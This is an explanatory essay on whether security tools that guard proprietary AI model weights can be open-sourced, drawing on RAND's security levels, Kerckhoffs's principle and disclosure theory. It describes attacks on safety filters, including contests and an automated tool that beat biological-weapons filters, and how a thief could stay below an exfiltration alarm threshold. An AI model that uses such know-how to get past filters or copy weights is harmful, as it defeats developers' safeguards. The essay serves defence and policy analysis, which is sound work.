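# Open-source security tools for AI and the confidentiality of proprietary models

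## What AI developers keep secret and what security tools do

Several leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, sell access to their most capable models but keep the models themselves secret. Customers send text to the developer's servers and get answers back, but they never receive the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers protect these secret, or proprietary, models with security tooling, which includes the software, file formats, standards and hardware designs that people use to protect, test or monitor AI systems. In conventional computing, much security tooling is open source, meaning that anyone may read, change and redistribute its source code, and many organisations often maintain it together. How much of the tooling for proprietary models can also be open source depends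 on what each tool contains and what an attacker could learn from it.

A developer might write a program to cap the amount of data leaving the servers that hold its model weights. Anthropic lists such "egress bandwidth controls" in its report on ASL-3, a tier of its safety scale. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time) fill terabytes, according to the US research organisation RAND (2024), so a cap makes them slow to steal. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes, which gives the security team that long to notice.

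The developer now wants to publish the program so that other companies can use it and look for mistakes in it. A thief who read the source code would learn that a cap exists and how the program counts traffic, but would not find the weights. The code also need not reveal the size of the cap, the machines it covers or the threshold for the alarm, provided that the engineers kept these in a separate settings file. A thief who had those settings could copy the weights just slowly enough to avoid setting off the alarm. The risk of publishing therefore depends on how well the engineers separated the settings from the code, and on whether the cap still works against someone who has read the code, a requirement cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle.

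Developers already choose which parts of their security documents to make public. Anthropic publishes its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of security and safety goals, with redactions. It says it does this to protect intellectual property and to avoid revealing too much about its current defences to attackers. All its full-time employees can read the unredacted version. Its February 2026 Risk Report has a public appendix on model weight security directly after a redacted one.

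### The assets, and whether a developer can replace them

Weights attract the widest range of thieves because a thief needs little else to misuse a model. According to RAND, the other requirements are computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training. RAND estimated the cost of computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. In a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) warned that criminals or a foreign state could run a stolen model without monitoring and strip out its safety training. The developer can train a new model, but the stolen copy will still work. Training is also expensive, with RAND citing reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini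 Ultra.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, are harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, find that they are scattered across code, documents, internal messages and employees' memories, and can leak in a conversation at a party. They are valuable because better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, almost a threefold gain each year. An insight is worth little to anyone without the computers, data and engineers to apply it, so the likely buyer is a rival developer or a state. A thief without those resources could still sell it. If someone had stolen the method of training models on human ratings before its inventors published it, they would have gained an advantage in every model they trained afterwards, though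 not a finished model. A developer cannot replace a leaked insight, but the loss shrinks as others make the same discovery, which can take anywhere from weeks to years.

Rivals would want a developer's training code (the programs that produce a model) and inference code (the programs that run it for customers) chiefly for the insights in them, which Thiergart notes can amount to a couple of lines. An intruder would look for bugs in the same code. After a leak, the developer can fix the bugs but cannot make the techniques secret again. Much of a developer's code is less sensitive than its training and inference code. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, recounts how the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code became public by mistake in March 2026. Claude Code is a programming application that calls the company's models but does not contain them.

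System prompts are the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a user's text. Competitors and people who try to persuade a model to break its rules both want them. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, but some defences depend on such text staying private. For example, one measure RAND lists is a privately known prefix that the developer's system adds ahead of each user's prompt.

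A filter is a separate model or rule set that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. An attacker with a copy of a filter model could privately test harmful requests until one got through. Developers can retrain filters and often do. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its filters against biological weapons requests, in contests that covered three generations of the filter in live use. Replacing a copied filter is only a partial remedy, because an attack that beat the old version may still beat the new one.

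Keys, the secret numbers that unlock encrypted data or prove an identity, are useful to any intruder. They are easy to change, but changing them doesn't protect anything a thief has already copied. Someone already planning a break-in can use the network layout and settings to learn which machine holds what, who can approve access and where the alarm thresholds are set. Staff can change a threshold in minutes, but rearranging a data centre takes far longer. RAND advises organisations that face state attackers to designate which details about the security of their model weights are sensitive.

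### Five kinds of security tooling

Defences around the weights, such as encryption and the traffic cap, control who can reach them and how they could leave. Anthropic also uses two-party authorization, so no employee can approve a sensitive action alone.

Attestation is a signed statement, issued by hardware, of exactly which software it is running; NVIDIA offers it on its H100 processors.

Testing tools send questions or attacks to a model or its defences and record the results. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a general open-source framework for such tests. Other testing tools are riskier to publish. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its own filters and compared it with the human entrants in its contests. Across 24 pairings of a test question with a version of the filter, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It took one to two days,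 while the contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic judged the results and reported the figures itself. If they are accurate, publishing the tool would let anyone who ran it find gaps in a biological weapons filter.

Filters and sandboxes control what passes between a model and the outside world. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. A sandbox, such as Google's open-source gVisor, is an isolated environment that limits what a program or an AI agent can reach.

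Shared components are the file formats, libraries and scanners that many developers build into their systems. One example is Safetensors, a file format for weights from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike some older formats, it has no place for code that could run when somebody opens the file. Shared components contain no secrets themselves, but they often handle the weights directly.

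### Four meanings of "open"

The word "open" covers four separate properties, and a tool can have one of them without the rest. The first is open source code, which Inspect and gVisor have. The second is open weights, which means that anyone can download a model's weights, whether or not its training code and data are public. Security tools can have open weights too, since many filters are models. Meta, for example, lets outsiders download the weights of its filter Llama Guard. The third is a published design or standard, which anyone can follow while keeping the resulting software private. The fourth is open participation, which means that outsiders can take part in the development. Software can have open source code without open participation. For example, anyone may use and change the source code of the database program SQLite, but its small team does not take contributions from the public.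 In AI security, companies have begun to organise joint work, for example through the Open Secure AI Alliance.

None of these properties requires a developer to open the model that the tool protects. In *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic says that it is implementing two published schemes, SSDF and SLSA. SSDF is a framework for secure software development from the US standards agency NIST, and SLSA is a set of levels for checking where software comes from and how it was built. Anyone can read both, but the weights of Anthropic's Claude models remain secret. Similarly, OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts connections between computers, can protect the traffic between a customer and a proprietary model. Its source code shows how the encryption works and contains nothing about the model.

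There is some evidence that specialists want more tools of this sort. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts on where effort would most improve AI security. A curated, open repository of trusted security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness, a score based on importance, the effort required and how much others were already doing. The sample was small, with 14 people in the workshop that scored the options. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose that several recommendations could enlarge its market, but the repository is not among those they name. *Closing the AI Security Gap* goes further and calls on developers to pay for security research and release suitable results as open source, such as tools for supply-chain checks, security investigations and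 model auditing.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

Developers and their critics largely discuss protecting weights in the terms that RAND set out in 2024. Its researchers interviewed some 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and catalogued 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four vectors involve running unauthorised code, four misusing credentials, four breaking the access control system and three bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights. Five are specific to AI, including model extraction, which recovers a secret model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries. Three need unusual access to data or networks, such as a wiretap, and three exploit suppliers. Seven involve physical access, up to a military takeover, and five use people, through bribery, extortion or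 placing a job candidate.

Publishing a security tool's source code mainly affects attacks that go through software. A thief who bribes an engineer gains little from reading the traffic cap's code, and even a flawless cap does little to stop someone who walks out with a disk. RAND concludes more generally that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

The interviewed experts also rated how feasible each vector was for five grades of attacker, and RAND defined a security level to match each grade:

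- SL1 is a system that can probably stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and those who attack at random.
- SL2 can probably stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals who invest moderate effort.
- SL3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
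- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states; RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve it.

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a capable state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

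RAND's advice on third-party software also varies by security level. At SL1, it recommends existing security products because it considers a company's home-made ones more likely to add flaws than to remove them. At SL3, code that touches the weights should use as little outside code as possible, and only code with a long record of trust. At SL5, the software should come from inside the organisation or from an extremely reliable supplier. These recommendations limit the use of outside components near the weights, but a developer could still write a tool entirely in-house and publish its source code.

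### The levels that developers reach in 2026

Little is publicly known about which of RAND's security levels AI developers meet. RAND describes the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so developers have no RAND certificate. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, said in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4 and that some were much lower. She called this her own estimate and said nobody had stated it publicly. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some SL4-type measures, namely allowing only approved programs to run and capping outgoing traffic, although Anthropic applies the cap in the network and SL4 requires it in hardware. Evidence about OpenAI is scarcer. The two estimates agree fairly well,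 but both are judgements by individuals outside the companies.

Developers describe their own security in more general terms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists the protection of weights among their shared elements. Anthropic's 2026 policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. For its current models, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks, which SL5 requires for stored weights, were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity and planned to run some models in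 isolated environments soon, but it had done little work on comparable physical security.

Outsiders have trouble checking even a specific promise. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that model weights are no safer than the cloud companies that host them, and that Anthropic has therefore probably broken a commitment to withstand corporate spies at those companies. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer left a note on the post, but the post's author was unsure how to interpret it. When a developer withholds the description of a defence, outsiders also cannot tell whether the defence depends on secrecy or has gaps that the description would reveal.

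The assets that a tool handles are a starting point for judging what its publication could expose.

| Kind of tool | Assets it handles in normal use | Assets it may also touch, depending on the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Defences around the weights | Weights, keys, network layout and settings | Inference code |
| Attestation | Keys, inference code | Weights, settings |
| Testing tools | None, if the tester sees only inputs and outputs | Weights, system prompts, filter models |
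| Filters and sandboxes | Filter models, settings | System prompts, network layout |
| Shared components | Weights, training and inference code | Algorithmic insights, keys |

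## What conventional software shows about open and secret designs

Cryptographers and software engineers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a defence's design should be kept secret. Some of the designs they published or hid have been in use long enough to show how each choice turned out.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and may "without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", as *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* translates it. The third is that the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they like. The key is the short secret they share, such as a word or a number, and the system is everything else, including the method, equipment and instructions.

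Kerckhoffs's reasoning depends on a cipher's method being harder to replace than its key. Many people have to know the method to use the cipher, so the enemy is likely to learn it eventually. Cedarville University's *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists four ways this can happen: mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering (working out a design from the finished device). The army then has to invent another method, build new equipment and retrain its operators, whereas if it loses only a key, it can pick a new one the same day. The lecture notes in METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* add that cipher designers easily make small mistakes, which open evaluation helps to catch.

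A cipher designer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the enemy already has the design, but can still keep it private. The US National Security Agency, for example, keeps some of its ciphers classified. A defence that relies on security through obscurity, by contrast, fails once an attacker understands it.

### Ciphers designed in public and in secret

The best-known public design is AES, the cipher that now protects most internet traffic. In 1997 NIST invited anyone to propose a successor to its ageing standard cipher, and in August 1998 it accepted 15 candidates. Cryptographers broke one of them, Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and picked Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in October 2000. It published the standard in November 2001. Almost 25 years later, the best published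 attack on the 128-bit version is only about four times faster than trying every key, which is still far too slow to be practical.

The MIFARE Classic chip card, sold from 1994 and used for public transport tickets in London and the Netherlands, relied on a secret cipher. In December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz showed that they had reconstructed much of the cipher by photographing the chip's circuits. Researchers at Radboud University then worked out the rest and found a way to recover a key in under a second after a brief exchange with a card reader. NXP, the manufacturer, asked a Dutch court to stop them from publishing, but the court refused in July 2008. Operators had to move to newer cards over the following years.

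The European standards body ETSI first published TETRA, a radio standard for police, emergency services and infrastructure companies, in 1995, but it kept the ciphers secret and gave them only to suppliers who signed confidentiality agreements. In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue reported that it had extracted the ciphers from a radio. One cipher, TEA1, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits, leaving about four billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can search in about a minute. ETSI decided later that year to publish the ciphers, and has since done so.

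Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, describes a similar case in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for some 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had noticed them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and in Anderson's judgement the technology became largely ineffective.

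These cases favour public design, but less decisively than people often claim. Nobody published a break of the secret ciphers in MIFARE Classic for 13 years or in TETRA for 28, although outsiders cannot know whether a criminal group or an intelligence agency broke them earlier. The worst weaknesses were MIFARE Classic's short 48-bit key and the deliberate weakening of TEA1. Secrecy did not cause them, but it kept buyers from noticing them. Midnight Blue found no comparable flaw in TEA2, which European police use, although it had been secret for just as long. The public and secret designs differed most clearly in when their flaws came to light. Reviewers broke MAGENTA before anyone depended on it, whereas the flaws in MIFARE Classic and TEA1 became public when the equipment was already in use across whole countries.

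### Anderson's argument that openness makes no difference

A handful of ciphers cannot show how openness affects security on average. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson used the statistics of software testing and concluded that, under ideal conditions, a large system is equally secure whether or not people can read its source code.

He started from a pattern that engineers had observed in large programs. To make a program run for an average of 100,000 hours between failures, they have to test it for at least 100,000 hours. Testers find the obvious bugs first, and the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. After ten minutes they might find a bug that appears about every ten minutes, and after half an hour, with some luck, one that appears every 42 minutes. After t hours of testing and repair, the program's failure rate is roughly K/t, where K depends on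 the quality of the original code. Doubling the total testing time therefore halves the failure rate.

The formula follows from how bugs vary in failure rate. A bug that causes failures at a rate ε goes undetected through t hours of random testing with probability e^(−εt). Anderson calculates that a large program contains about (K/ε)dε bugs with rates between ε and ε + dε, so rare bugs far outnumber common ones. Each undetected bug adds ε to the program's failure rate. Multiplying these three quantities gives K·e^(−εt)dε, and summing over all values of ε gives K/t.

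Now suppose that the vendor withholds the source code and that this makes every bug λ times harder to find. In t hours, testers find only as many bugs as they would have found in t/λ hours with the source, so more bugs remain. Someone who had the source would make the program fail at a rate of λK/t. But the attackers lack the source too and work λ times more slowly, so the λ cancels and the rate is again K/t.

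Anderson's claim that open and closed systems are equally secure is theoretical, and in the later paper he lists its assumptions: there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent of each other, people find them at random and the vendor fixes each one immediately. He compares his result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue. When governments auctioned mobile phone licences, small differences in the rules led to huge differences in revenue because the auctions didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem was still useful because it showed which assumptions to check.

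### When the balance tips

An AI developer's internal security tool departs from Anderson's ideal because the developer's engineers test it with the source code, while attackers work without it. If the developer keeps the code secret, attackers find flaws at a rate of K/(λt). If it publishes the code, attackers gain the source, but outside testers may multiply the testing hours by some number n, and the rate becomes K/(nt). Publishing improves security only if n is greater than λ.

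The figures below illustrate this with Anderson's formula and invented inputs: K is 1, the developer tests for 10,000 hours, and λ is 10.

| What happens to the code | Total testing hours | Can attackers read it? | Average attack hours needed to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays secret | 10,000 | No | 100,000 |
| The developer publishes it and n = 3 | 30,000 | Yes | 30,000 |
| The developer publishes it and n = 30 | 300,000 | Yes | 300,000 |
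| It stays secret at first, then leaks | 10,000 | Yes | 10,000 |

Publishing makes the attackers' work more than three times easier with n = 3, but three times harder with n = 30. The worst outcome is that attackers obtain code that only insiders have tested, which is the loss Kerckhoffs had in mind. On these figures, if the chance of a leak is above about 26 per cent, publishing gives attackers a lower average rate of success than attempting secrecy, even with n = 3.

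Anderson thought the insiders' advantage would disappear quickly in commercial software. A vendor might have dozens of staff testing with the source, followed by tens of thousands of outside users testing without it. Even if λ were 100, the outsiders' work would soon outweigh the insiders'. A tool that runs only inside one company's data centres has no large group of outside users to test it, so its developer could keep the advantage for as long as the code stays secret.

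The value of n is also uncertain, because publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. Anderson pointed out that security depends on the scrutiny a component gets, and that volunteers tend to fix what irritates them. He doubted that they would study the software for smartcard readers as closely as a hostile government might. A tool for guarding the weights of a frontier model could have the same problem, since few outsiders run anything like it. An hour of outside review may still be more useful than an hour of the vendor's own testing, because people trying to break a system find more flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor.

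Rare bugs favour attackers even under heavy scrutiny. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one of them, but a defender who spends a million hours has only about a one in a thousand chance of having found that bug.

Vendors do not fix every flaw immediately. Anderson's group once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Open-source projects can also be slow, because many have few people to do the work. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 flaws that its AI models found and that it disclosed to 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629, or about 12 per cent. Many of the reports may be recent, so the share could rise, but finding a flaw does not make a program safer if nobody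 fixes it.

AI models that find bugs could change both λ and n. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious flaws in both open-source and closed-source programs. If such models make secret code almost as easy to attack as public code, λ falls towards 1 and secrecy loses its value. A developer can also run the models on its own code to add testing hours without publishing the code. Anthropic initially gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, so for a while those defenders had a testing tool that most attackers lacked. Neither source gives separate results for open and closed code, so they don't show how far λ has fallen.

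### Whether scrutiny reduces flaws

The model predicts that continued testing makes a program safer, though slowly. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), looked for this effect in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and traced each to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 (62 per cent) were already in the code when the study period began in May 1998.

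Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. In a statistical model that fitted the data, the expected rate fell from 0.051 reports a day at the start to 0.024 at the end, and an estimated two-thirds or so of the original flaws had been found. But progress was slow. Half of the old flaws found had survived for at least 2.6 years after the release of the first version studied, in code that anyone could read.

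*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* extended the OpenBSD study to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities, and added the web browser Firefox. Flaws per line of code fell over time in both programs, but newly written code was not reliably safer than older code had been when it was new. Although both programs are open source, Firefox had roughly ten times as many flaws per line as OpenBSD, so public source code alone did not determine how secure they were. Shi, Zou and colleagues attribute the gap partly to OpenBSD's thorough manual audit, and they warn that Firefox may attract more people looking for flaws.

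Counting reported flaws measures security imperfectly. Ozment and Schechter could not tell how many people were searching for flaws or how skilled they were, so a fall in reports might mean that people had lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. After the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, the library's developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016, and the count rose as the project's health improved. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of severity, and OpenBSD's developers had added protections that made many flaws less harmful.

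*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) reports that new software often has a "honeymoon" before anyone finds the first vulnerability, and that its length depends mainly on how familiar people are with the system. This conflicts with Anderson's formula early in a product's life, because ordinary testing should find the easiest flaws soonest. Reusing older code led to more vulnerabilities, and people found them sooner. A newly written private tool might therefore look safe simply because few attackers know it yet.

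None of these studies compares an open program with a closed version of the same program. Anderson asked for research on code that had split into an open and a closed version, which would come much closer to measuring the effect of publication. The OpenBSD results show that years of public scrutiny and repair can reduce the flaws in old code, but they also show how much that scrutiny misses. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, since patched, which must have been in the public code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied.

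### Swire's conditions for disclosure

The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain why computer experts distrust secrecy while armies insist on it. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message to a security mailing list about his article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he weighs how much a disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Publishing the source code of widely used software gives attackers little information they could not find anyway, and it helps programmers learn of flaws and fix them. An army that publishes a map of its minefield, however, helps the enemy a great deal and has little to learn from outsiders.

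In Swire's model, hiding a defence is most useful against a first attack. It becomes less useful as attackers strike more often, learn more from each attempt and share more of what they learn. It becomes more useful if the defender can change the hidden feature between attacks. For example, a covered pit will catch the first intruder, but later intruders will know to avoid it unless the defender moves it. Hiding is least useful for a mass-market program, because attackers can try attacks millions of times on their own computers and post the results online.

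Attackers learn much more from each attempt against some defences than against others. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights Swire's example of surveillance, where secrecy helps a great deal. Keeping the threshold of an alarm on outgoing data secret helps in a similar way, because a thief who stays below it doesn't learn how close he came to setting it off. A filter on a public AI service reveals more, because a user sees at once whether it blocked a request and can try again with different wording. The developer can still count the attempts and close the account, which the vendor of a program on someone's own computer cannot do.

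Swire concluded that there is no logical or necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, replied on the same mailing list that this was wrong. He asked whether Swire would know if someone had hacked him that day, and whether he would know if someone had stolen his chair. Swire's factors can partly account for this objection, since a defender who does not notice an attack cannot adapt to it. Aitel's point matters more when the asset is information, because someone can copy a file and leave the original in place, so the owner may never find out.

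In a later article, Swire separated the security reasons for secrecy from the competitive ones. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a company may hide something as a trade secret, or publish it to win customers for an open standard, regardless of the effect on attackers. Anthropic gives both kinds of reason for the redactions in its safety roadmap, but an outsider who sees only a redaction cannot tell which kind applies to it.

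### Whether the software lessons apply to AI

In the early debates about publishing AI research, both sides borrowed arguments from software security. When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it called the delay "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics replied that attackers could build such models themselves, that defenders needed to study them, and that security through obscurity does not work.

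*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that neither side could assume these ideas would carry over. Disclosing a software flaw usually helps defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers would also have a fair chance of finding the flaw by themselves. Where those conditions do not hold, disclosure can do more harm than good. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, with a system that had no master key, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

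Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that many misuses of AI resemble the master key. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's useful habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection might help, but deploying it could mean monitoring private calls and accepting false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their attacks. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news, found that once a detector had removed the text it recognised, the remaining text was harder to catch unless they retrained the detector on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason against making a detection system freely available. They tentatively conclude that publication will harm security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than it does in computer security.

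Supporters of publication gave several arguments. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and released it to show that a malicious group could do the same and that withholding the original was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some states might manage such research unaided, but reply that many other wrongdoers have less access to AI talent and computing power. They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and say that researchers should ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, accepted that such models carried dangers but argued that researchers needed access to them to build defences. His argument is strongest where a good defence exists. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which suggests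 that the early fears about that model were exaggerated but is little evidence about more capable models.

The argument applies only partly to security tools, because Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that people could misuse. A flaw in the code of a traffic cap is an ordinary software flaw, which the developer can patch on its own servers within hours. Filters are closer to the cases that worried Shevlane and Dafoe, since an attack may survive retraining. But as they note, a developer that runs its model as a service can impose a fix centrally. It can replace a filter for every customer at once, whereas nobody can recall model weights that people have downloaded.

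Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that the attackers who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it alone. If a developer published the code that protects its model weights, amateurs would probably be unable to exploit it, and a leading intelligence agency could probably obtain or reconstruct it even if it stayed secret. Attackers in between, such as the cybercrime groups that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop, would benefit most.

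### Weights compared with a key

One way to apply Kerckhoffs's principle to AI is to treat the weights as the key, so that a developer could publish everything else. Weights resemble keys in that both are strings of numbers that have to stay secret, but weights lack the properties that make keys useful.

Size is the one difference between keys and model weights that helps the defender. The longest AES key is 32 bytes, which an employee could copy onto a scrap of paper. Two terabytes of weights are about 60 billion times larger, so a cap on outgoing data can delay their theft for weeks but would not stop the theft of a key.

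Weights are harder to guard than encryption keys because of how developers use them. An organisation can lock a key inside a small device that performs the encryption and never releases the key. Weights have to be available to many processors at once to serve every customer's requests. Each answer also depends on the weights, which makes model extraction possible, whereas a good cipher's encrypted messages reveal nothing useful about its key.

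The most serious difference between keys and weights is what happens after a theft. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents could change the key at will, and creating a new one today costs practically nothing. Replacing weights means paying for another training run, and the stolen copy still works. Organisations also change keys on a schedule in case someone has secretly copied one. Developers have no similar precaution for weights, so Aitel's question about whether anyone would know of a theft is especially awkward for AI companies.

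In Kerckhoffs's terms, model weights are closer to the message than to the key. The message is what the enemy wants, and its owner cannot make it secret again after the enemy has read it. An AI developer's keys are the encryption keys for stored weights and the credentials that give staff and machines access to them, all of which the developer can change. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore applies to the defences around the weights. A developer should build these defences to withstand an attacker who knows how they work, and should keep the secrets they depend on small and easy to replace.

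A developer that does this may still have good reason to hide some details. Anderson's formula describes average failure rates over a long period, which suits a program whose owner can repair it after each attack. But a single theft of model weights is enough to cause permanent harm. Swire's model suggests that hiding a feature works best against the first attack, so an undisclosed alarm or unexpected check may be worth having even if it would fail against repeated attempts.

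## Publishing the defences that guard model weights

Most defences around model weights combine a general method, which the developer could publish, with details such as keys, limits and lists of people, which it can keep private and change. Some defences are much easier to divide this way than others.

### How the main defences work

Developers first reduce the number of places where the weights are stored. Training produces backups, unfinished versions and copies for the researchers who study or adjust the model, and a thief can target the least protected copy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that so many teams help build a large language model that many people end up with access to its weights. It describes a dedicated team that continually checks who can reach each part of the system and how they use it, and looks for access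 to remove.

Most people and programs need only a model's answers, so a developer can keep the weights on a small group of machines that accept a few kinds of request, such as running a prompt, and return only the result. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, recommends hardening every interface to the weights, including those for employees, against copying and against changes by one person acting alone. Some researchers need freer access, for instance to retrain a model or study its internal activity. For the most flexible access, Nevo suggests networks with no outside connection.

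Requiring two people to approve access protects the weights against a single dishonest employee or stolen account. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person has to authorise the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. An attacker could guess, without reading the source code of such a system, that he would have to deceive or recruit two people.

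A limit on outgoing data is useful when an intruder has already got past the other defences and reached the weights. Tamper-resistant hardware protects the weights from someone who can touch the machines. For example, it may erase the data inside a chip if it detects that somebody has opened the casing.

### The arithmetic of an outgoing-data limit

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. Copying it takes 11.6 days at one megabyte per second, or about 28 hours at ten. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles these times. An intruder who controls a machine next to the weights might shrink them to half a byte each before copying. This would halve the one-byte times but make the stolen model somewhat worse.

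A thief who knows the limit can work out how long he has to stay unnoticed, then decide whether to try a smaller model or bribe someone to carry out a disk instead. He still can't copy any faster. The table below shows why the duration matters, assuming that the thief uses the whole limit and that defenders have the same chance, p, of noticing him each day. He finishes a copy lasting T days with probability (1 − p)^T. The values of p are invented.

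| Outgoing limit | Time to copy 1 TB | Thief's chance of finishing if p is 10% | Thief's chance of finishing if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 30% | 1.6% |
| 10 MB per second | 28 hours | 89% | 66% |
| 100 MB per second | 2.8 hours | 99% | 96% |

These chances are the same whether or not the thief knows the limit, but knowing the alarm threshold would help him. Suppose the limit is one megabyte per second and an alarm sounds when unexplained traffic passes 0.2 megabytes per second. A thief who knows both numbers can stay just below the threshold and finish in about 58 days. One who knows only the limit has to guess the threshold, and will either trigger the alarm or copy more slowly than he needs to. A developer could therefore publish a low limit with little added risk, but should keep the threshold secret.

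The limit also has to leave room for the model's legitimate output. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so one megabyte per second can carry roughly 250,000 tokens per second. To make stealing one terabyte take a year, a developer would need a limit of about 32 kilobytes per second, or 8,000 tokens per second. That might be enough for a research group but not for a service with millions of customers.

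### What Anthropic has disclosed about its limits

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. It aims to make the limits low enough that a thief who had compromised much of the rest of the company's systems would still find it very hard to finish copying the weights before being detected. In the accompanying report, Anthropic calls the limits more unusual and experimental than the other measures it describes. They had already been useful in another way, because engineers had to work out how data was leaving the company's systems before they could restrict it.

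Neither document gives a rate. Anthropic also said it was still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its security controls, but did not say how many there were or whether any affected the outgoing limits. Other developers can copy the idea, but they cannot tell how much protection it gives Anthropic. Limits of one and 100 megabytes per second would both fit the description, although a theft would take 100 times longer under the lower one. Publishing the figure would do Anthropic little harm if the limit is low, but if it is high, attackers would learn that a quick theft is feasible, so outsiders cannot infer much from the company's silence.

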